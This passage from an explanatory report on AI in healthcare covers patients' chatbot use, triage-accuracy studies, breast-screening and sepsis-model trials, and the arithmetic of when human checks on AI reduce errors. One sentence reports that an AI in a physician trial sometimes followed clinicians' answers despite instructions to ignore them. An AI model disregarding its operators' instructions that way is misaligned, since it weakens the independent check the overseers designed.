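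Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg, quoted by heise online, considers the models' score when tested alone somewhat misleading, because people with experience of LLMs probably wrote the queries for that test. Her objection doesn't affect the comparison with people who used their usual resources. A more serious limitation is that the participants weren't ill. Real patients know exactly how their pain feels, but they may also be frightened or confused.

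### Tests with newer models

The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a newer consumer tool from OpenAI on 60 written cases, with no human users. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%).

That figure comes from just two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In 128 other responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke, the tool never underestimated the urgency. Its advice changed more easily in borderline cases, where the recommended urgency changed in 13.3% of responses when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise.

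The format of the answer also affects the error rate. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the four emergency cases, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses when they had to choose a letter from a list, and in 50% when they answered a patient-style message in prose. But every prose answer marked as an error recommended same-day care instead of an immediate trip to the emergency department.

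In 60% of the prose answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report, which leaves the last human check to the patient. A man having an asthma attack, for example, might have to judge whether he is too breathless to finish a sentence.

Google researchers ran a trial with real patients and a newer model than those tested at Oxford. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with 802 US adults preparing for a medical appointment. All used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but some had a version that led them through steps such as describing their symptoms and listing questions for the doctor. In a survey afterwards, 74% of respondents who had used this version felt prepared, compared with 57% of those who had used the basic chatbot. Since everyone used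 a chatbot, the trial can't show whether AI prepares patients better than a search engine or a handwritten list.

Patients' and clinicians' ratings of the conversations were not significantly correlated, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether advice is sound. In KFF's first poll, 92% of people who had used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers.

### Differences between younger and older adults

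The surveys show clear age differences in how much people use AI for health and why.

| | Younger adults | Older adults | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots for health | 44% of those aged 18–29 | 17% of those aged 65 or over | Pew Research Center |
| Used AI for mental health advice in the past year | 28% of those aged 18–29 | 8% of those aged 50 or over | KFF |
| Turned to AI largely because they had no regular clinician or couldn't get an appointment | 38% of users under 30 | 6% of users aged 50 or over | KFF |
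| Turned to AI largely because they couldn't afford a clinician | 29% of users under 30 | 12% of users aged 50 or over | KFF |
| Use AI for research before seeing a doctor | 69% of recent users aged 18–29 | 43% of recent users aged 65 or over | Gallup |

The gap in use appears at older ages, as it does among US doctors. Pew found that 40% of people aged 30 to 49 and 32% of those aged 50 to 64 used chatbots for health. As in the surveys of doctors, either age or birth cohort could explain these differences.

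Younger adults are less likely to check AI health advice with a doctor. In KFF's first poll, 21% of people aged 18 to 29 had used AI for physical health advice and not followed up with a doctor, about twice the share among people aged 30 or over. Since 36% of the younger group had used AI for this purpose, roughly 58% of those users did not follow up, compared with about 42% of users of all ages. Some probably had minor complaints. Younger adults are more likely to be uninsured and to have low incomes, so others may have had no doctor to ask, and telling them to be more sceptical of AI would not solve that problem.

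Younger adults are also more confident that they can tell true health information from false when it comes from a chatbot, according to KFF's second poll, but KFF did not test whether they can. They don't trust AI for everything. They use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, but 49% of those under 30 told Pew that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% said they do more to help.

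Older adults use AI less, but a wrong answer could do them more harm because they tend to have more illnesses and take more medicines. The greater harm is a reasonable assumption, but the surveys didn't measure it. Older users seem more likely to have a clinician who could correct a mistake, as few of them turned to AI because they didn't have one.

Some older people who use chatbots may find it hard to judge the answers. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* (Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 574 US adults aged 50 or over. Among those with inadequate health literacy, meaning difficulty understanding health information, 79% had used ChatGPT for medical information, compared with 60% of the others. But use was also higher among people with more education.

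Overall, 63% of these participants had used ChatGPT for medical information, far more than Pew's figures for older adults suggest. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online survey platform, and 93% used the internet more than once a day. The figure therefore represents older people who are comfortable online rather than older people in general.

### Who can spot wrong advice?

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot conversations. Five contained wrong advice, which an average of about 23% of participants thought was accurate. The share ranged from 11% for advice about heartburn to 36% for advice about a headache with disturbed vision.

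Participants also rejected good advice. On average, about 14% disagreed that correct answers were accurate, and 30% did so for one answer about a child with a high fever. Warnings that the chatbot was not a doctor had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion.

Age had no significant association with trust in the advice. This is weak evidence that age doesn't matter, because only 19 participants were 55 or over and the analysis tested whether older people trusted the advice more overall, not whether they were worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Someone who trusts every answer a little and someone who trusts only the correct ones could have the same average trust.

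The study has other weaknesses. An AI wrote the conversations, and the researchers decided which advice was wrong without asking a clinician to confirm it. They also didn't vary wording and accuracy independently. Hesitant wording made little difference to participants, who generally thought the chatbot sounded confident either way. That fits the concern that fluent answers seem authoritative but doesn't show that fluency misled anyone.

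Surveys have measured age differences in AI use, access to care and confidence. The beliefs that older people are easier to mislead and that familiarity with technology protects young people are still assumptions.

### Patients as a check on clinicians

A patient who uses a chatbot may catch something a clinician has missed. Suppose a doctor attributes a woman's tiredness to stress. A chatbot suggests that an underactive thyroid could also explain it, and she asks for a blood test. In the Gallup survey, 22% of people who had used AI for health said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 46% said it had made them more confident when talking to a clinician. These are patients' impressions, and some of the problems may not have been real.

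The patient's check is also less independent if the doctor has consulted the same AI. Patients often can't tell whether this has happened. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 46% of adults were unsure whether clinicians had ever used AI in their care, and 72% said it was extremely or very important that clinicians tell them when it is used. Among those aged 18 to 29, 68% held this view, compared with 76% of those aged 65 or over. Knowing that AI had drafted a note might give a patient a reason to read the medicine list more closely.

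Checking the AI-generated information patients bring to appointments also takes time. In a vendor survey covered by Fierce Healthcare (*Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*), 42% of 254 patients said they frequently brought such information, and 59% said clinicians welcomed or engaged with it. Tan and colleagues note that appointments in the UK and Japan often last ten minutes or less. Spending three minutes explaining why an AI's suggestion is unlikely would take up almost a third of a ten-minute visit, though a well-prepared list of symptoms might save as much time.

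AI can also lead patients to make appointments they don't need. ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 65% of responses to cases that patients could have managed at home, usually by advising a routine visit to a doctor.

AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that 46% of US physicians would never or rarely want patients to use AI to interpret radiology results, and 49% said the same of pathology results. But patients now often receive their results before a doctor has explained them, and in KFF's first poll, 28% of people who had used AI for health gave this as a major reason for using it.

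### Where care is hard to get

For someone who can't see a doctor, the alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine, a relative's opinion or nothing. In the Gallup survey, 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year said they had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. In another Pew survey, reported by Healthcare Dive, 11% of uninsured people and 7% of insured people used AI for health information often or extremely often. The difference remained after Pew accounted for age, income and other factors.

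AI may also help people who find it hard to talk to their doctor. In Pew's June survey, 18% of adults said they used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Gallup found that 21% of recent users turned to AI because a clinician had made them feel dismissed or ignored.

The Oxford trial only weakly supports using chatbots to fill these gaps. Compared with people's usual resources, the chatbots made no difference to the choice of action and made people worse at identifying the condition. But the models had the medical knowledge to do much better, and asking the right questions might help people use it. In the Google trial, clinicians rated 67% of conversations with the step-by-step version as comprehensive throughout, compared with 51% with the basic chatbot.

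An insured patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot may still see a doctor a few days later. Someone with no doctor depends much more on the chatbot's advice about when they need urgent care, whatever it costs. The models in the Oxford study were much worse at this kind of decision than at diagnosis, choosing the right action only 56.3% of the time even when given the full scenario.

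## When does a human check make care safer?

A human check reduces errors only if the person corrects more AI mistakes than they introduce by overruling correct answers. As an AI becomes more accurate, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to wrongly overrule, so a check that once helped can start to do harm. In a Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings. But clinicians at the bedside cannot see every AI failure, because some appear only in data on many patients.

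### The arithmetic of a check

Suppose an AI gives a wrong answer in a share *e* of cases. A person reviews every answer, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *w* of the right ones by changing them. The share of answers that are wrong after the check is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first part is the AI errors the person lets through, and the second is the errors the person adds. Over-reliance lowers *c*, and under-reliance raises *w*. The check helps only when the person corrects more errors than they add, which means *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*.

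The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases if the person corrects 60% of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its right answers.

| | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the check | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the person corrects | 30 | 6 |
| Errors the person adds | 19 | About 20 |
| Errors after the check | 39 | About 24 |

The same person, working equally well, removes about a fifth of the errors in the first case and more than doubles them in the second. The break-even point is an AI error rate of w / (c + w), or about 3.2% here. Catching more errors would not be enough to make the check on the better AI worthwhile, because even someone who corrected all ten would still add about 20. To reduce the total while correcting 60% of errors, the person would have to spoil fewer than about six right answers in 1,000.

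The CORA experiment provides real values for *c* and *w*. Physicians answered questions alone and then saw an LLM's answer. CORA was wrong in about 92 of 736 decisions. Physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those, so *c* was about 34%. They finished with a wrong answer in about 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so *w* was about 10%. In total, they made 128 errors, compared with 92 if they had copied CORA.

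The values of *c* and *w* may change when a hospital buys a better tool. Staff who trust the new tool may overrule fewer of its right answers but also catch fewer of its mistakes.

### A reader who has seen the AI's answer

A hospital might estimate *c* by testing how well its staff do the task alone. The estimate would probably be too optimistic, because people may catch fewer of the AI's mistakes once they have seen its answer. In the NHS mammography experiment, readers found 71% of the cancers that the software missed when they couldn't see its output, but only 39% when they could.

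If software with that effect missed 10% of cancers, about three cancers in 100 would get past both the software and a reader working alone, compared with about six in 100 if the reader saw the software's output first. These numbers are rough because the experiment was small.

One way to keep a human check independent is to hide the AI's answer until the person has finished. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD mammography trial did not know the AI's result when they read the images. They remained independent of the AI until they met to discuss the cases it had flagged.

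Hiding the answer also has a cost. A reader who never sees a correct mark on a small tumour can't benefit from it.

### How much each error matters

The formula weights all errors equally, but a missed case of sepsis can kill, while a needless blood test usually does little harm. In the example with the 1% error rate, the person corrects six errors and adds about 20. The check would still be worthwhile if the average corrected error would have done more than 3.3 times as much harm as the average new one.

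A check can make care more dangerous even if it reduces the number of errors. Suppose a doctor corrects 30 trivial mistakes in drafted treatment plans but deletes one correct warning about a fatal drug interaction. To judge whether the check makes care safer, a hospital would need to know which errors people correct and which they add.

### Fewer human readings in breast screening

Errors are seldom spread evenly, so a hospital could check only the cases where they are most likely. Suppose 41 of the AI's 50 errors are among 100 cases that it marks as uncertain, and the other nine are among the remaining 900. If the person checks all 1,000 cases, 39 errors remain, as before. If they check only the 100 uncertain cases, about 27 errors remain, and they do a tenth of the work.

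The Swedish breast screening trial, known as MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), applied a similar idea. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how it randomly assigned 105,934 women to the standard two readings or to AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and the score determined how many radiologists read it:

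- **Scores 1 to 9:** one radiologist read the mammogram.
- **Score 10:** two radiologists read it. This applied to 7.2% of the women.
- **The very highest scores:** two radiologists read the mammogram, with instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm. This applied to 1.2% of the women.

The trial therefore had at least one radiologist read every woman's mammograms, and the AI never made the final decision. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. They could also refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

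| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They include cancers the screening missed, so they are the best test of whether doing fewer readings did harm.

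*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12% lower rate of interval cancers in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The investigators had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the result meets the trial's standard for safety but doesn't prove a reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the interval cancer results alone can't show that.

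Dropping the second reading probably led to few missed cancers, because a second reader adds few to those already found. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader found an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. In earlier studies, the same software gave a score of 10 to 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening, so a second reader of the other mammograms would have very few cancers left to find.

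The AI seems to have more than made up for the lost readings by helping the radiologists who remained. They read each mammogram before turning on the software's marks, but they could see its risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists more alert when cancer was likely and less inclined to raise false alarms when it was not. Seeing the score early gave radiologists useful information but made their readings somewhat less independent of the AI.

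That exchange could harm a woman whose cancer gets a low score, because the only person who reads her mammogram sees the reassuring score first. Invasive lobular cancer, which can look subtle on a mammogram, was the only major type that radiologists found less often with AI (in 31 women, compared with 40 without it). The difference could easily be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that lobular cancers tend to get low scores.

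The radiologists also spared many women unnecessary tests, which the AI could not have done alone. They recalled only 38.9% of the women with the very highest scores, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Automatic recall would have brought back about 400 women in addition to the 1,110 whom radiologists recalled. Most of these extra recalls would have been false alarms, but a few of the women may have had cancers that the radiologists wrongly dismissed.

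MASAI has a weakness that matters particularly for overdependence, because the same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. If working with AI made them less careful in sessions without it, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists, the comparison group would have done worse and the AI would look better than it is. The published results can't rule this out.

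The trial also used one company's software, and a single unit did all the reading. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses covered overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Other studies have had similar results. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites two studies without random assignment in which AI support raised cancer detection by 17% and 18%.

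MASAI supports dropping the second reading of most mammograms, but it provides no direct evidence about dropping the first, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone.

### Doctors who scored below the AI

MASAI's radiologists worked well with their software, but doctors have had less success with LLMs. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, a model from 2023, as well as their normal reference sources. The researchers scored the diagnoses physicians considered, the evidence they gave for and against each one, their final diagnosis and their proposed next steps.

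Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the physicians with GPT-4 had received the same answers and submitted them unchanged, they would have scored about 16 points higher.

The trial can't show how much of the gap came from physicians rejecting right answers, although the result looks like severe under-reliance. The physicians wrote their own questions to GPT-4 without any training, while the researchers refined their instructions and gave it each case in full when testing GPT-4 alone. Some physicians may never have seen the answers that scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, notes that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory and that the trial did not identify why the benefit was limited.

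Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a physician. Clinicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and summarised them, so "GPT-4 alone" depended on a good deal of human work.

The group's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), examined decisions about treatment and further tests. Ninety-two physicians worked on five cases in which new information arrived in stages. Physicians averaged 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, and GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%. Those with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case.

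In this trial, physicians scored higher with GPT-4 than without it, but not measurably higher than GPT-4 alone. The scoring may have hidden some of the physicians' contribution. It gave points for good suggestions but took none away for bad ones, so a physician who deleted a dangerous suggestion from GPT-4 would have gained nothing. In a separate rating of possible harm, the share of answers that could have caused severe harm was about the same with GPT-4 (7.7%) as without it (7.5%).

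### The o1-preview study

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a Harvard-led team (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) gave some of the same cases to a newer model, OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. Its median score was 97% on the six diagnostic cases and 86% on the five treatment cases. GPT-4's median on the treatment cases had been 42%, about the same as the 41% for physicians using it.

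The team also used records from real patients at a Boston emergency department. The full version of o1, released in December 2024, and two senior physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages of a patient's visit. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who or what had written them, and said they couldn't tell for about 84% of the lists. The table shows how often the lists from o1 and each physician contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it, in the 79 cases covered by the 2024 preprint.

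| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The final version of the study appeared in *Science* in April 2026 and covered 76 emergency cases, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*. By then, the models were more than a year old.

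The study shows that an AI can beat physicians at this task, but not that it would do better alone than with a physician checking its answers. When patients arrived, o1 failed to list the right diagnosis for about a third of them. By the formula, a doctor who corrected only 30% of those failures would still reduce errors, provided they spoiled fewer than about 16% of o1's correct lists. Brodeur and colleagues did not test whether a doctor's check would reduce errors, because no physician reviewed the AI's answers.

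The comparison also left out much of a doctor's work. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the AI used only text, while emergency doctors also have to interpret images and sounds. Many of their decisions are about who needs treatment first and who can go home, rather than the exact diagnosis. A study that scored only the diagnosis would also miss a risk that Brodeur described to eWeek in *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model might get the diagnosis right but "suggest unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to harm".

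### Newer systems and real clinics

A much larger Chinese study suggests that doctors still don't use some of the useful output AI gives them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, asked 250 physicians from 98 institutions to write treatment plans for difficult lung cancer cases. An expert panel had listed what a good plan for each patient should cover. Physicians' plans scored 53 out of 100 without help, 61 with a search tool and 66 with an AI system called MedGPT Clinical Explorer. The AI's own plans were shorter but scored 19 points higher than those of physicians who used it.

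The physicians may have left out some points because they thought them unimportant. Several members of the team work for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, the model the system runs on. The study took place offline, so no patient received any of the treatments.

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with an LLM did better on average than clinicians without one. They also cite a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone. Bokov, Panin and colleagues also compared newer models on published cases. GPT-5.6-Sol did best, but no doctors used the models in that test.

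There is less evidence from working clinics. The Kenyan study of AI Consult found that clinicians with an LLM made fewer errors than those without one. That is good evidence for adding AI to human care, but it doesn't show how much clinicians improve on the AI's own decisions. No trial in a working clinic appears to have compared an LLM's decisions with the same decisions after a doctor had checked them. Such a trial would be hard to justify ethically for dangerous conditions, but researchers could record the AI's recommendation before the doctor saw it, then compare the recommendation and the doctor's decision with what happened to the patient.

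### Failures that no bedside check can reveal

A nurse who receives an AI alert can examine that patient, but the alert doesn't show her which patients the software missed or whether it performs worse than its maker promised. The Epic Sepsis Model is an example of how large these hidden failures can be.

Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. At the detection and false-alert rates cited by *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the model would raise about 275 alerts for every 100 patients with sepsis, 33 correct and 242 false. Even if nurses checked every alert perfectly, treating the 33 patients and dismissing the 242 false alarms, their checks would not help the other 67 patients with sepsis, who would have had no alert.

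The nurses might not know that anything was wrong. Sepsis is uncommon, so even a good model produces many false alarms. Staff would find some of the 67 patients in other ways, but nobody could work out how many the model had missed without checking the records of every patient with sepsis.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, say that the first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor, which may have contributed to its poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. If that order raises the patient's score, the alert may only repeat what the doctor has worked out. This possible flaw was even harder to spot, because a clinician checking at the bedside would find that the patient really was ill and conclude that the alert was right, even though it had come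 too late to help.

Outside researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the model separated patients who develop sepsis from those who do not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Sánchez reports an AUC of 0.63 for the first version and notes that staff had not detected in routine use that its predicted risks matched actual risks poorly (poor calibration).

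Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, while the first version ran silently for comparison. The new version did better everywhere, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

But the results varied so much between hospitals that one hospital's figures would be a poor guide for another. One health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 to identify 60% of sepsis cases, while another had to set it at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

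A sepsis model can seem accurate when judged by hospital stay and still give staff many false alerts. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, so a patient may trigger many alerts during one stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 when researchers counted each stay once, but only 0.62 when they counted each prediction. At the prediction level, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

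Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. Many hospitals may not have acted on the earlier findings. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version for live predictions in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Which human checks could go

The best candidates for removal are checks that take a lot of work, rarely correct an important error and are backed up by another safeguard. The second reading of low-risk mammograms meets all three conditions, since one radiologist still reads each image and most women return for screening within two years. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

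Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, without a specialist reviewing the images. The system detected 87.2% of people with the disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. A specialist might have caught some of the missed cases but might also have wrongly cleared people whom the AI had correctly flagged, and the trial did not test which effect would be larger.

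Checks that seem to achieve little can still be worth keeping. A radiologist's disagreement with the software can be an early sign that the software has begun to fail, and that sign is lost if nobody reads the images. Radiologists who read 44% fewer mammograms also get less practice, which could matter when the software breaks down.

Hospitals could keep some of that protection by having people examine a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. Suppose a hospital reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen cases that the AI had cleared and found no errors. If the reviewers had missed nothing, the hospital could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.3%. Ten errors would suggest a rate of around 1%, and the hospital could look at how serious the errors were before deciding whether to bring back the full check.

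## What keeps human checks working?

Researchers have tested only a few safeguards against poor checking, and most either did little or reduced one kind of error while adding another. Explanations barely helped clinicians resist a biased AI, and hiding doubtful predictions led clinicians to undertreat patients. A reminder shown when a doctor and an AI disagreed worked better, though only in one small experiment with written cases. Hospitals could directly measure how well clinicians check AI output by planting known errors, but none appears to have published results.

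### Judging before or after seeing the AI

Clinicians who record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Seeing the AI's answer first saves time and may suggest a disease they would not have considered.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before they answered with showing it afterwards. They gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered alone, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then kept or revised their answers. The AI also set out where it and the physician disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

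| Way of working | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI (the second group's first answers) | 75% | Not reported separately |
| Own answer first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | Not applicable |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. Answering first also took longer. Without the six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds per case, or about 15 minutes a day for a doctor who consults the AI on ten patients.

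These results don't show which order protects better against wrong advice. The AI scored higher than the unaided physicians, so following it usually helped, and the researchers didn't deliberately add errors to its advice. Among physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's answer was followed by higher scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower scores in 12.

A smaller experiment suggests that answering first makes people more resistant to all advice, good or bad. In *Who Goes First?* (Chappidi, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Answering first may therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, a trade-off that is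 worthwhile only if the AI errs often or its errors are dangerous.

The method can also fail because the clinician influences the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases in which the physician had answered first and 29 in which the AI had. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the physician-first cases, but in only 3% of the AI-first cases. The AI sometimes followed the physician even though it had been instructed to ignore the physician's answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also reports that, in tests of eight models, a clinician's reasoning sometimes improved the AI's advice and sometimes made it worse. A hospital could avoid this influence by having the software store the clinician's answer and send the AI only the case.

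Another option is to show advice only when a clinician asks for it, as Gaube and colleagues suggested after their X-ray experiment. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this with people comparing faces. Participants who asked for advice followed it more readily, right or wrong, than those who saw it automatically. Those who didn't ask avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed correct advice, so overall accuracy did not change significantly.

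### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let clinicians see when an AI has reached its answer for a bad reason. For images, the explanation is often a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the prediction.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested image-based explanations with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was causing each patient's breathing failure. They first worked without AI, then saw three cases with a standard AI and three with one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw the explanations. The table shows how accuracy changed from the unaided average of 73.0%.

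| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

When the AI was biased, explanations recovered only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Even if the true gain were 7.2 points, the top of the 95% confidence interval, more than a third of the harm would remain. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. For example, a doctor who sees a heatmap over the lower lung may take it as support for pneumonia without checking whether that area looks abnormal.

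Explaining an AI's predictions adds little to doctors' accuracy when the predictions are good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant.

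Written explanations may weaken human checks by persuading people. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. The citations in the CORA experiment may have had a similar effect.

Some explanations do help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes one study of clinicians in which explanations helped participants accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also found that people sometimes relied too much on AI when explanations were very reassuring. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a paper on how people use AI to answer general questions, cites research suggesting that explanations work better when they reveal where an AI may fail. A note that the software performs poorly on bedside X-rays might therefore be more useful than a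 heatmap, and it would take only a few seconds to read.

### Displayed uncertainty

Software can show how confident it is in each answer to help clinicians decide which ones to check most carefully. This works only if about nine in ten of the answers it marks as 90% certain are right, and *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that modern AI models are often poorly calibrated. It cites a medical study in which displaying confidence improved diagnostic accuracy, but in the paper's own experiment, the AI's confidence poorly predicted whether people changed their answers.

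An AI's output may also be uncertain in the same cases that leave the clinician unsure. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined how doctors used AI to assess Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Doctors who switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice tended to be less confident, and the AI's assessments were often unstable in those cases. The study did not test showing doctors the AI's uncertainty. Doing so might have prompted them to take a biopsy or call a colleague, though it would not have given them the right answer.

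Software can go further and hide its doubtful predictions, an approach called selective prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of breathing failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw every prediction. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of doubtful predictions.

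For conditions where the AI's prediction was wrong or doubtful, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% when they saw its predictions. Hiding those predictions restored some of the lost accuracy. But clinicians were then significantly more likely than without AI to leave patients who needed treatment untreated, especially if they had never used AI in their clinical work.

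Perhaps participants in that group took the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. If so, telling them otherwise did not prevent the mistake, even though each of them had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment for these patients.

The experiment also gave the method an unrealistic advantage. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the software hid every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. In a hospital, the software would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and it would show clinicians some wrong ones as if they were reliable.

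### Prompts for a second look

A prompt can interrupt clinicians before they finalise a decision so that they reconsider it or give a reason for it. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions, and *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research outside medicine in which they reduced over-reliance.

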